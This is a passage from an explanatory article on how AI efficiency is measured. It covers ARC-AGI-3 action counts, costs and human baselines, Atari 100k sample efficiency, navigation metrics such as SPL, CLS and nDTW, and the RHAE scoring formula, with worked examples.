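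A token count also depends on whether it includes the tokens a model reads. In planning its steps, GTA1 read 87 million tokens and wrote 10 million, and the reading made up about two thirds of the planning cost. Even a count that includes both treats a token from a huge model the same as one from a tiny model, though the huge model does far more computing to produce it. People don't think in tokens, so there is no human figure to compare with.

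### Moves with free thinking

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves. This allows a direct comparison between people and AI systems, because both play on the same grid with the same controls. It also lets an agent replace moves with computation. For example, if an agent has worked out the rules of a game with four possible moves per turn, it can examine all 1,024 sequences of five moves without adding to its action count. Some agents also write a simulator of the game to practise in.

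People can also trade time for fewer moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, some testers who had found the solution to a level reset it so that they could finish it more efficiently, though this usually took them longer overall. But testers were under more pressure than a model to limit their thinking time. ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. It also paid them a bonus for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had little reason to spend another 15 minutes on a game to save ten moves. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

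Computation can't replace every move, however. In a game with no instructions, a system has to press a key to find out what it does. The move count is therefore still useful, because it measures how much evidence a system needs from the environment when it can think for as long as its operator will pay for.

More reasoning does not always cost more. ARC Prize reports that, in the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves, its run of the 55 semi-private games cost $23,457 with no reasoning and $17,332 at the highest setting. Astra may have needed fewer calls when it reasoned more about each one, as Gemini 3 Flash Preview did. If so, measuring efficiency in actions or in dollars would have favoured the same setting.

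Leaving thinking out of the score is harder to justify outside turn-based games. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run used $571 of tokens. Portal is a short puzzle game that many people finish in an evening. Counting only actions could make the run look quick, even though it took 24 hours.

### What Astra and people cost

Astra's highest-effort run used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline but cost roughly $315 per game. ARC Prize reports that it paid human testers $115 per session, plus $5 for each game solved, and that they attempted about nine games per session. Leaving out the bonus, that is about $12.78 per game, which makes Astra about 25 times as expensive.

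That ratio compares the cost of a human attempt with the cost of an Astra attempt, and Astra's attempts nearly always solved the game. ARC Prize has released the human records for the 25 public games, where people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts. At $12.78 per attempt plus the bonus, a human solution cost about $35, which lowers the ratio to about nine. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, so a human solution probably cost more there, which would make the ratio lower still.

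The human fee also comes to about $77 an hour, because it has to be high enough to get members of the public to travel to a testing centre in San Francisco. At $20 an hour, the ten minutes that a tester spent on an average game would cost $3.33. Astra's bill is a list price, which depends on what OpenAI decides to charge as well as on the computing involved. A price cut would make Astra look more efficient without changing how it plays.

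On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.2 cost less per task than people did. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of the puzzles at $1.90 per task, while people received $5 per task plus a fee for showing up. AI systems can also play the newer ARC-AGI-3 games much more cheaply than by calling a frontier model. ARC Prize's December results show that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using a system that can run offline.

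ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by the brain is a closer match for the cost of running an AI system than a tester's fee. It assumes that a brain runs on 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour:

$$0.020\ \text{kW} \times 1.5\ \text{h} \times \$0.20/\text{kWh} = \$0.006\ \text{per session}$$

That is about 0.067 cents for each of the nine games, and Astra's $315 per game is roughly 470,000 times as much. But this compares the cost of electricity alone with a retail price that also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. The fair comparison would be with the electricity that Astra's servers used, which ARC Prize doesn't report. If electricity made up 1% of the price, Astra would have used $3.15 worth per game, still about 4,700 times the figure for the brain. The brain also needs a body to keep it alive, and people pay for food rather than electricity. The calculation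 makes it plausible that people use far less energy than Astra to play these games, but it doesn't show how much less.

Despite these problems, costs are becoming more useful as the scores converge. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. When systems score this closely, a buyer would learn more from the bill and running time than from the action-based score.

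### Practice before the test

An agent uses moves, time and money during the test, but training samples before it. The standard test of sample efficiency in reinforcement learning is Atari 100k, which gives an untrained agent 100,000 decisions to learn each of 26 old video games. Each decision lasts four frames, so this amounts to 400,000 frames, as *From Observations to Events* (2026) notes. At 60 frames per second, that is about 1 hour and 51 minutes of play.

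Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score. *JEDI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

Here $A$, $H$ and $R$ are the points that the agent, the human player and random button presses earn in the game. An agent that does no better than random gets 0, and one that matches the human player gets 1, or 100%.

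Many of the best-known methods learn a *world model*, a simulator of the game that the agent builds from its own experience. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent uses the real game only to build the model, and does its trial and error inside the model, where practice uses no samples. As in ARC-AGI-3, computation replaces experience. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports about 3.5 hours of training for each game, nearly twice as long as the play itself.

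By average score, such programs passed the human reference years ago. EfficientZero, which combines a learned model with a search through possible moves, averaged about 190% in 2021, with a median above 100%. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) compares several later world-model programs:

| Program | Year | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 125% | 49% |
| STORM | 2023 | 126.7% | 58.4% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | 146% | 37% |
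| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 156.6% | 71.3% |

The medians are so much lower because high scores in a few games raise the mean. For example, *NASDAQ* (2026), a newer learning method, scores 75 in Boxing, where the human reference is 12.1, which gives it a normalised score of 624%. It reaches 14% in Alien and 3% in Bank Heist. Its mean over these three games would be 214%, although it scores far below the human reference in two of them.

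Some work in 2026 aims for breadth instead of a higher average. *Mixture-of-World Models* reached a mean of 110.4% with a single model for all 26 games, close to the 114.2% its developers measured when they reran STORM. Two hours of practice is enough for a program to beat the human reference by a wide margin in some games, but many recent methods still fall short of that reference in most games.

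The human reference is not fully comparable with the agents' scores, because the players brought earlier learning to the games. *Mixture-of-World Models* says that they got to know each game under the same limit on practice. But they were professionals, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes, and the limit doesn't count the games they had played before or anything else they had learned. This earlier learning matters in Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person sees the road and tries to cross it, but an agent that presses buttons at random will almost never get across, so it may never discover that crossing is the goal. DreamerV3 scored 0, and the human reference is about 30.

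Pretraining gives a language model a similar advantage, which its action count in ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out. There is no obvious way to add such prior knowledge to the count, since nobody knows, for example, how to convert a person's childhood experience into an equivalent number of Atari frames.

A benchmark designer can decide how much prior training to allow. If every system must start untrained, counting samples compares learning methods fairly, but the human score is only a reference point because people bring prior experience. If pretrained models are allowed, the count measures how quickly each one learns this particular environment using what it already knows. People can then take part on similar terms, since they can't set aside their prior knowledge either.

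Evaluators should also count samples directly instead of converting them into training time. Yokoyama and colleagues trained each of their navigation agents for 150 million steps, which would take nearly five years at one step per second. With 64 copies of the agent practising in parallel, training took about 30 hours.

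## Choosing what performance to compare against

A robot that walked 50 metres to find a fridge may have searched as well as anyone could, or it may have wandered. To measure its efficiency, an evaluator has to compare that distance with a reference performance. SPL uses the shortest path from the start to the goal, which is the route someone would take if they already knew where the goal was.

### The cost of not knowing where the goal is

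Suppose a robot stands where three dead-end corridors meet, each 10 metres long. The goal is at the end of one of them, all three are equally likely, and the robot has to reach the end of a corridor to see what is there. The best it can do is try them one after another. It walks 10 metres if its first choice is right, 30 if its second is (in, back, and in again), and 50 if it has to try all three. The shortest path is 10 metres every time, so the robot's expected SPL is

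$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{10}{10}+\frac{10}{30}+\frac{10}{50}\right)\approx 0.51$$

No robot can beat this average without knowing something about where the goal is. Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) point out in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* that even people can't reach an SPL of 1 under these conditions. The ceiling also depends on the building, dropping to about 0.21 with ten corridors instead of three. An SPL of 0.5 could therefore mean nearly perfect searching in one building and walking twice as far as necessary in another.

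The agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained could score close to 1 because it received the goal's coordinates, unlike an agent that has to look for a fridge. It still had to find a way through the building, but it could always use the coordinates to work out the goal's direction.

SPL can still show which of two agents searches better in the same buildings. Suppose one of three corridors has kitchen tiles, and the fridge is in that corridor 80% of the time and in each of the other two 10% of the time. A robot that tries the tiled corridor first has an expected SPL of 0.85. It scores well because it knows where people keep fridges, which a search benchmark should reward. But a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the robot fell 15% short of what was possible.

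Batra and colleagues also warn against comparing SPL across datasets with different path lengths. One wasted metre halves the score when the goal is a metre away, but lowers it by only about 3% when the goal is 30 metres away.

### What search theory uses instead

Computer scientists who study search also compare the searcher with someone who knows where the target is. The *competitive ratio* of a search strategy is the distance it travels divided by the distance to the target, in the worst case. They then work out the best ratio any strategy could achieve, so they know what counts as a good result.

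The standard example is a search along a line, often called the cow-path problem, which *Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane* (2025) traces back to work by Beck in 1964. A cow stands on a long straight road, with a haystack at least one kilometre away in an unknown direction. If she picks a direction and never turns round, she may never find it. She can instead walk 1 kilometre to the right, return to her starting point, walk 2 kilometres to the left, return, and keep switching sides and doubling the distance.

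The worst case is a haystack just beyond one of her turning points. If it is slightly more than 4 kilometres to the right, she turns back just before reaching it, and then goes 8 kilometres to the left and back. She has walked 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 kilometres by the time she sets out to the right again. The last 4 bring the total to 34, or 8.5 times the direct distance. In general, if the haystack is just past a turning point $2^k$ kilometres away, the ratio is

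$$\frac{2\,(1+2+4+\dots+2^{k+1})+2^k}{2^k}=9-\frac{2}{2^k}$$

This ratio approaches 9. *A Nearly Tight Lower Bound for the d-Dimensional Cow-Path Problem* (2022) notes that no deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 9, though a randomised strategy can lower the expected ratio to about 4.59. A ratio of 9 corresponds to an SPL of 0.11, which is a very low score but the best that a deterministic strategy can guarantee.

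With $w$ roads leading from the starting point instead of two directions, the best deterministic ratio is

$$1+\frac{2w^w}{(w-1)^{w-1}}$$

as Ma and Yin (2026), in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, report. For three roads this is 14.5. The robot in the three corridors had a worst case of only 5, because it knew that each corridor ended after 10 metres.

Angelopoulos, Dürr and Jin (2018), in *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search*, point out that infinitely many strategies achieve the worst-case ratio of 9. They also measure how quickly the searcher explores the line. By that measure, the doubling strategy does worse than a more aggressive one with the same worst-case guarantee.

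Nobody has a figure equivalent to the 9 for finding a fridge in an ordinary home. Such a figure would depend on how people arrange their homes and how much a searcher could be expected to know about those arrangements. An evaluator can instead have a competent searcher do the same task in the same buildings and measure how far it walks.

### An exploring expert as the reference

*StopWatch* (Liu et al.) leaves SPL out of its main results on the grounds that the shortest path is an unfair reference for a task that requires search. An appendix reports SPL alongside a variant that replaces the shortest path with the path an exploring expert takes in the same episode. The expert is a program that heads for the edges of the explored area until the goal comes into view, then walks up to it. It explores the same way whatever the goal is.

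The table gives the results on kinds of object that had never been goals in training, using the corrected labels and stopping rule.

| System | Success rate | SPL | Score against the expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopWatch | 69.6% | 0.365 | 0.507 |
| VLFM | 52.8% | 0.302 | 0.398 |
| LightNav-0 | 60.8% | 0.280 | 0.380 |
| Uni-NaVid | 41.0% | 0.167 | 0.230 |
| Nav-R² | 34.0% | 0.144 | 0.199 |
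| DAgRL | 26.0% | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| StopWatch's policy with correct object information | 91.6% | 0.488 | 0.681 |

All the scores rise, but the six competing systems stay in the same order. The order is also unchanged on the two other benchmarks where Liu and colleagues made the comparison, so SPL would have been enough to show which system is best.

Changing the comparison matters more for judging how much room for improvement remains. With correct information about the objects in view, the policy finds the goal in more than nine episodes out of ten, yet its SPL is below the 0.5 that Anderson and colleagues considered good. Its successful episodes average 53% efficiency by SPL and 74% against the expert, so a large part of the apparent waste was unavoidable searching.

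The expert's path also has problems as a reference. The expert missed the goal in 4% of the episodes behind the table and in 24% on another benchmark, MP3D-OV. Evaluators must either drop those episodes, which removes some of the hardest searches, or use another reference for them. The expert also doesn't use the fact that fridges are usually in kitchens, so an agent that does can beat it. Because SPL is capped, the score doesn't show by how much.

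Comparing against a single expert run also makes the score depend on luck. Suppose the expert always tries the three corridors from left to right, and a robot tries them from right to left. Both search perfectly. If the target is in the left corridor, the expert walks 10 metres and the robot walks 50. If it is in the middle, both walk 30, and if it is on the right, the expert walks 50 and the robot walks 10. With each score capped at 1, the robot averages 0.73, while a robot that copies the expert's order scores 1.

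This could favour StopWatch, which learned by imitating the same expert. The table shows little sign of that. Switching to the expert's path raised StopWatch's score by 39%, LightNav-0's by 36% and DAgRL's by 47%. Still, it would be safer to run the expert several times with its arbitrary choices randomised and use its average path length. In the corridors that average is 30 metres, and both robots would score 0.87.

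### When several objects would do

Batra and colleagues recommend measuring to the object nearest the start. This rule is simple and doesn't depend on what the agent does, but it makes the reference even harder to match. Suppose one chair is 3 metres away behind a wall and another is 12 metres away in plain sight. A robot that goes straight to the chair it can see, as most people would, scores 3/12, or 0.25.

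How much this rule matters depends on the dataset. The 2020 Habitat challenge, which Batra and colleagues describe, had on average four objects of each kind per building, while RoboTHOR, another set of simulated homes, had one. The rule makes no difference when there is only one object to find. The rule also makes the reference depend on the labels. If nobody labelled the nearest couch, or somebody labelled it "sofa" in a test that looks for "couch", the evaluator measures to a couch farther away and the reference becomes too lenient. An exploring expert helps here too, because it has to find an object before it can walk to it.

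### When the shortest path is the wrong path

In instruction-following navigation, a robot receives directions such as "walk past the sofa, turn left at the stairs and wait by the door". Reaching the door by another route may be useless, or dangerous if the directions lead around a hazard.

*Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes et al., 2019) shows how badly SPL can fail to measure whether an agent follows instructions. In its example, an agent that ignores the instructions and takes a direct route to the goal gets an SPL of 1, while an agent that stays close to the winding route the instructions describe gets 0.17.

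Researchers had overlooked the problem partly because every described route in Room-to-Room, the usual dataset, was already the shortest path to its goal. Jain and colleagues joined pairs of these routes to make a dataset of longer ones, Room-for-Room. Its routes average about 20 metres, while the shortest paths between the same endpoints average about 10. A robot that followed such a route perfectly would lose about half its SPL.

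They proposed a score called *Coverage weighted by Length Score* (CLS), which compares the agent's whole path with the described one. It multiplies two parts. *Path coverage* (PC) measures how close the agent came to each point on the described route:

$$\text{PC}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\exp\left(-\frac{d(r,P)}{d_{th}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the described route, a list of $|R|$ points, and $P$ is the agent's path. The distance from point $r$ to the nearest point on that path is $d(r,P)$. Stopping within $d_{th}$ of the goal counts as a success, and $d_{th}$ is usually 3 metres in these buildings. A point the agent passed through adds 1 to the sum, and a point it missed by 3 metres adds about 0.37.

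The other part is a *length score* (LS), which penalises paths that are too long or too short for the coverage they achieved:

$$\text{LS}=\frac{L}{L+|L-p|},\qquad L=\text{PC}\times\text{length of the described route}$$

where $p$ is the length of the agent's path. An agent with a coverage of 0.5 should have walked about half the length of the route. In the earlier example, CLS gives the agent that ignored the instructions 0.23 and the one that stayed close to the route 0.87.

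Jain and colleagues then trained one version of an agent just to reach the goal and another to reach it with a high CLS. They tested both on Room-for-Room in buildings the agents had not seen, first with the full instructions and then with only about the last five words.

| Trained to | Success rate | SPL | CLS | CLS with only the last words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 28.6% | 0.102 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
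| Reach the goal and follow the route | 26.1% | 0.077 | 0.346 | 0.253 |

The agent trained only to reach the goal scores higher on SPL than the other agent, even though removing most of the instructions made no difference to how well it followed the route. Its CLS is slightly below the 0.223 of an agent that wanders at random. That random score also makes the other agent's 0.346 less impressive than it looks, which is a good reason to publish a random agent's score alongside any measure of this kind.

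CLS also ignores the order in which the agent visits places. If the instructions are to fetch the newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back, visiting the bedroom first defeats the purpose. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, adapted a method from speech recognition to deal with this. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs up the points of two paths. Every point needs at least one partner, the starts and the ends go together, and the pairing can never move backwards along either path. Of all the pairings that satisfy these rules, DTW uses the one with the smallest total distance between partners. The normalised score is

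$$\text{nDTW}=\exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}}{|R|\times d_{th}}\right)$$

Three places, A, B and C, are each 6 metres from the other two. The instructions are to go from A to B to C and back to A, but the robot goes from A to C to B and back to A. It visits every place and walks the right distance, so its CLS is a perfect 1. For nDTW, the best pairing matches A with A at both ends, and B with C and C with B in the middle, for a total distance of 12 metres. With four points and a threshold of 3 metres, the nDTW is exp(−12/(4 × 3)), or about 0.37.

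To check that the score reflects what people want, Ilharco and colleagues showed nine raters a reference path and five alternatives, and asked which alternative they would prefer if they had told a robot to take the reference path. nDTW matched the raters' ranking better than CLS did in 162 sets of paths and worse in 46. SDTW, a version that scores failed episodes as 0, matched it better than SPL did in 219 sets and worse in 17. The comparison with CLS is more informative, because a question about following a given path was almost bound to favour measures of path similarity over SPL. In 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* listed both DTW scores among the field's metrics.

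Krantz et al. defend SPL for this task in *Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*. They moved the Room-to-Room routes into a simulator where robots can walk anywhere instead of jumping between fixed points. They worried that a robot might lower its SPL there by following its instructions, so they calculated the SPL of an oracle that takes the shortest path through all the waypoints on the described route. The oracle scored 0.968 over the whole dataset and 0.959 in the validation buildings kept out of training. They concluded that SPL was still valid for evaluation and training.

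The calculation shows that a robot loses very little of its score by following the instructions on these routes. But a robot that ignored the instructions and took the shortest path would still score 1, so the calculation doesn't show that disobedience lowers the score. The result also doesn't carry over to Room-for-Room, whose routes include deliberate detours. Still, a similar check is easy and useful before adopting any reference. A designer can calculate the scores of an agent that does exactly what the user wants and one that reaches the goal while ignoring what the user wants, then see whether the gap is large enough.

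### First-time human players

Another way to avoid the problem of hidden knowledge is to compare an AI system with human newcomers, although newcomers still bring what they know from other games.

"Human performance" can mean many things. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness for models that play games, uses several human references, including the median score of people recruited online and the average accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees. It also includes results from a novice and from an expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls, and it uses the novice's results to represent first-time play.

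ARC Prize ran a much larger study for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports 458 participants, while the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The participants were members of the public, and nobody told them the study was related to AI. About ten people tried each game. If fewer than two of them completed every level, the designers revised the game or dropped it.

At launch in March 2026, the reference for each level was the second-best of these first-time players. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the foundation left out the best player to avoid relying on an outlier. In April it switched to the median player because it had found a level where luck mattered too much. Players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one made it impossible to finish in the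 minimum number of actions.

In the three-corridor problem, if ten people each choose corridors at random, at least two will pick the right one first about 90% of the time. The second-best player will then have walked 10 metres, so the human reference is no easier than the shortest path. The median player will usually have walked 30 metres, the same as the average for an exploring expert.

ARC Prize raised the cap on level scores at the same time as it made the baseline easier, and reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. The best models scored 0.5% or less at launch and failed most levels, so an easier baseline could not have helped them much.

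### The people the median leaves out

ARC Prize ranks only the players who completed the level, from fewest actions to most, and uses the middle player's action count as the baseline. If an even number of players finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the third-place player sets the baseline whether four people or five finished.

Suppose twelve people try a level and six complete it, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 36. Three people did better and eight did worse, counting the six who never finished. An AI system that takes 36 actions matches the "median human" but outperforms two thirds of the people who tried.

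The effect is strongest on the last levels, which also carry the most weight in the score. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half the players finished. Only 2 of the 12 people who played the game sp80 finished it, so the baseline on its last level is the slower of those two. All 10 players finished r11l, so the baseline on its last level is the sixth-fastest of 10. A system that matches the baseline has therefore outperformed 10 of 12 people on the last level of sp80 and 4 of 10 on the last level of r11l.

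With so few finishers, the baseline also depends heavily on chance. LessWrong user momom2 makes this criticism in *momom2's shortform*, which compares the baselines with ARC Prize's estimates of the fewest possible actions and finds the baselines very noisy. A baseline might be close to optimal in one game and far from it in another, in which case beating it by 20% could be trivial in some games and impossible in others.

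Some of the people who failed might have succeeded with more patience. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far short of the time limit. The bonus depended on the number of games solved, so participants had a reason to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. Other decisions make the human figures look better. The foundation excluded sessions where people rushed through games with little effort, and counted a session as an attempt only if it included more than 30 actions.

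### Why 100% and 48% can both be right

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

These statements can both be true. If ten people play the same ten games, and each person solves two and each game has two solvers, then people as a group can solve 100% of the games, but the average person solves 20%.

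OpenAI's human figure of 48% is plausible, although OpenAI had a reason to favor a low one because it was explaining why its own model had scored badly. Testers completed 42% of their attempts at the public games, and they would also have received partial credit for many of the rest. Using the paper's graphs and help from Anthropic's model Claude, momom2 roughly estimated the human average at between 40% and 80%. The average is probably lower on the harder semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

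The same confusion affected the previous benchmark. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, again because at least two people had solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the technical report that the average participant solved at most about 53% of the tasks used for official scores. The leaderboard's 98% for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who had attempted every task.

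The "at least two" rule also lets through some games that few people can complete. If only one person in ten can complete a game, there is still about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will. The designers tried hundreds of candidate games, so a few like this may well have ended up in the benchmark.

The 100% human score reported when ARC-AGI-3 launched pools the successes of many people, but an average of roughly 48% would still have put people far ahead of the AI systems, which all scored below 1%. momom2 therefore went too far in describing the contrast as "basically p-hacking". The choice of human figure became more important in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with changed settings, which is far below 100% but fairly close to 48%. An evaluator can prevent this confusion by scoring every tester with the formula used for AI systems and publishing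 the average beside the share of people who finished each level.

GPT-6 Astra now beats the median finisher on nearly every level, so that baseline is no longer much use for comparing the strongest systems. ARC Prize has two tougher references that could still separate them: the estimated minimum for someone who understands the game, and the best first-run performance, which combines the records for each level, even if different people set them. But as with the shortest path, a newcomer may need luck as well as skill to match either reference, and nobody should expect a score of 100% against them.

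## Turning counts into a single score

For each level that an AI system finishes, an evaluator has two numbers, the system's action count and the reference count. The evaluator has to choose how to combine hundreds of these pairs into one score and how to score unfinished levels. These choices can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the counts.

### The RHAE formula

The ARC Prize Foundation calculates RHAE, the score of ARC-AGI-3, in four steps:

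1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline by the agent's action count, square the result, and cap it at 1.15. An unfinished level scores 0.
2. For each game, take a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
3. Cap the game score at the completed levels' share of the total weight.
4. Average the game scores.

For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the level score $s_\ell$ and the game score $S$ are

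$$s_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

$$S=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1s_1+2s_2+\dots+ks_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the human baseline for level $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ is the agent's action count. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% on the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each choice. The foundation scores levels separately because their lengths differ so much. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used the total for the whole game, five wasted moves on level 6 would count for more than everything the agent did on level 1. Separate scores also show where an agent is weak.

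The drawback is that wasted moves lower the score much more on short levels. Three wasted moves reduce the score to 33% on a level with a baseline of 4, but only to 89% on a level with a baseline of 50. Because early levels have low weight, this affects the overall score less when the short levels come early.

ARC Prize weights later levels more heavily because early ones are easy and an agent can sometimes pass them by chance. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. The paper uses five levels in its examples, but the actual games have at least six, and the longest public one has ten. The last level of that game counts for 18%.

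Under this rule, the score depends heavily on how many levels are counted. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games that borrows RHAE, reports one score for the first five levels of each game and another for all twenty. An agent that matches the reference on the first five levels and then gets stuck scores 100% on the five-level measure and 7% on the twenty-level one.

The cap on level scores stops one extreme result from dominating. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds an exploit that takes 2, the ratio is 10, or 100 after squaring, which would outweigh every other level in the game. The cap was originally 1, but ARC Prize found that some testers beat the baseline by a wide margin on most levels but still scored below 100% because of a single weak level. Raising the cap to 1.15 lets a good result on one level make up for a slightly poor result on another.

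The cap on game scores keeps this surplus from making up for a level that the agent never finished. An agent that earned 1.15 on the first four levels of a five-level game would score 76.7% without the cap. The cap lowers this to 66.7%, the same score as an agent that only matched the baseline on those levels.

ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. This saves money, since a full evaluation of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation expects this to have a negligible effect on scores, because a level finished at five times the baseline would earn only 4%.

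An agent stopped on one level also loses the points for every later level. Suppose an agent matches people on four levels of a five-level game but needs six times the baseline on level 3, where it is slow to understand a new mechanic. If it may continue, it scores about 81%. If the evaluator stops it on level 3, it scores 20%. An evaluator who uses such a cut-off should report how often it ended a game.

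### Squaring before or after the cap

The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper differs slightly from the one above. It applies the cap before squaring:

$$s_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2$$

A level could then score up to 1.15², or about 132%. But the text of the same paper and the foundation's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) describes the cap as 1.15 times the human baseline, which could mean either maximum.

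The scoring software appears to square first and cap afterwards. ARC Prize (2026) says in its toolkit's release notes that the April change raised the cap on the level score from 100% to 115%. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper on an agent that writes its own simulator of each game, says the official scorecards use the formula that squares first. *VISTA*, whose scores come from the official scorer, gives the same formula.

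The order of squaring and capping affects how much a good level can make up for a bad one. For example, an agent might reach the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. If the software squares first, the agent needs about 7% fewer actions than people to reach the cap, and it can then use up to 20% more than people on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it needs 13% fewer actions to reach the cap and can use up to 68% more on the last level. Anyone who reimplements RHAE from the paper's equation may therefore score agents near human level too high. The two versions give the same result for agents that are slower than people on every level.

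### How squaring changes a ranking

Three agents play a five-level game. Agent A finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Agent B matches the baseline on four levels and fails the fifth. Agent C matches it on three and fails the fourth.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games completed | 100% | 0% | 0% | A, then B and C tied |
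| Levels completed | 100% | 80% | 60% | A, B, C |
| RHAE without squaring | 50% | 66.7% | 40% | B, A, C |
| RHAE | 25% | 66.7% | 40% | B, C, A |

A is the only agent that can finish the game, but RHAE ranks it last. Squaring changes A's score but not B's or C's, because the square of 1 is 1.

The exponent can also take values other than 1 and 2. With an exponent of $x$, A's score is $2^{-x}$, which falls below B's once $x$ exceeds about 0.58 and below C's once it exceeds about 1.32. The exponent therefore determines how heavily the score penalizes being slow compared with failing. Under RHAE, an agent that finishes this game with 60% more actions than people ranks below one that gives up after level 3.

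ARC Prize added squaring to its toolkit on 9 March 2026, the month the benchmark launched. It argues that a plain ratio rewards inefficient play too much, since an agent that takes twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. It says squaring makes it easier to tell near-human performance from clearly worse performance.

Squaring the score widens the gaps between agents close to human level but narrows them among slower agents. Going from the human action count to twice that count lowers the score by 50 points without squaring and 75 with it. Between twice and five times the human count, the difference is 30 points without squaring and 21 with it. Between five and ten times, squaring reduces the difference from 10 points to 3. Squaring therefore suits a benchmark meant to test whether AI systems have reached human efficiency, but it is less suitable for tracking the progress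 of systems that are still far below it.

Chollet's definition of intelligence also offers little support for squaring, since it divides by prior knowledge plus experience but does not square the result. Squaring rewards a few very efficient levels more than steady play, which makes gambling more attractive.

momom2 objects that the formula punishes anything below human level and hides anything above it, which makes it close to a yes-or-no measure. The complaint about low scores is exaggerated. An agent that takes 20% more actions than people still gets 69% on a level, and one that takes 50% more gets 44%. In practice, intermediate scores are common. When *OPINE-World*'s agent played the 25 public games using Claude Opus 4.8, it scored 100% on 12 games and between 2.6% and 92.4% on the other 13. It had completed eight of those 13, so on these it lost points only for using too many actions.

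The complaint about high scores is fair, because once an agent uses 7% fewer actions than people on a level, further improvement earns nothing. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, so readers can distinguish runs with the same RHAE. *Witness* reports a version without the caps.

Ranking C above A is hard to defend in a measure of how quickly systems learn. A worked out every mechanic in the game, though slowly, while C never acquired the skills that the last two levels require. A designer who agrees can use the plain ratio, which puts A between the other two, or publish completion and efficiency separately. A designer who prefers C should be able to explain why finishing every level slowly deserves a lower score than failing the last two.

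### Known problems with SPL

SPL has no squaring or level weights, but its formula also has side effects. Batra and colleagues listed several that they thought specialists understood but other researchers might not. SPL doesn't penalize robots for turning on the spot, gives no credit for near misses, varies a lot by chance, and can't be used to compare results across datasets with different path lengths.

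SPL gives no credit for near misses because its success term is either 1 or 0. Suppose a robot has to stop within one metre of a refrigerator 30 metres away. If it walks straight there and stops 1.1 metres short, its SPL is 0, the same as that of a robot that never leaves its starting point. This makes SPL nearly useless for telling whether a weak system is improving, since the system may get much closer to its goals for months before it starts to succeed.

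Soft SPL is a partial remedy. AI Habitat's *SoftSPL*, a documentation page for a navigation simulator, describes it as SPL with a graded measure of success instead of a yes-or-no one. In its usual form, the score for an episode is

$$\text{Soft SPL}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{d}{\ell}\right)\times\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ \ell)}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, $d$ is the distance still left when the agent stops, and $p$ is the length of the path it took. The robot that stopped 1.1 metres away now scores 1 − 1.1/30, or about 0.96, and the one that never moved still scores 0.

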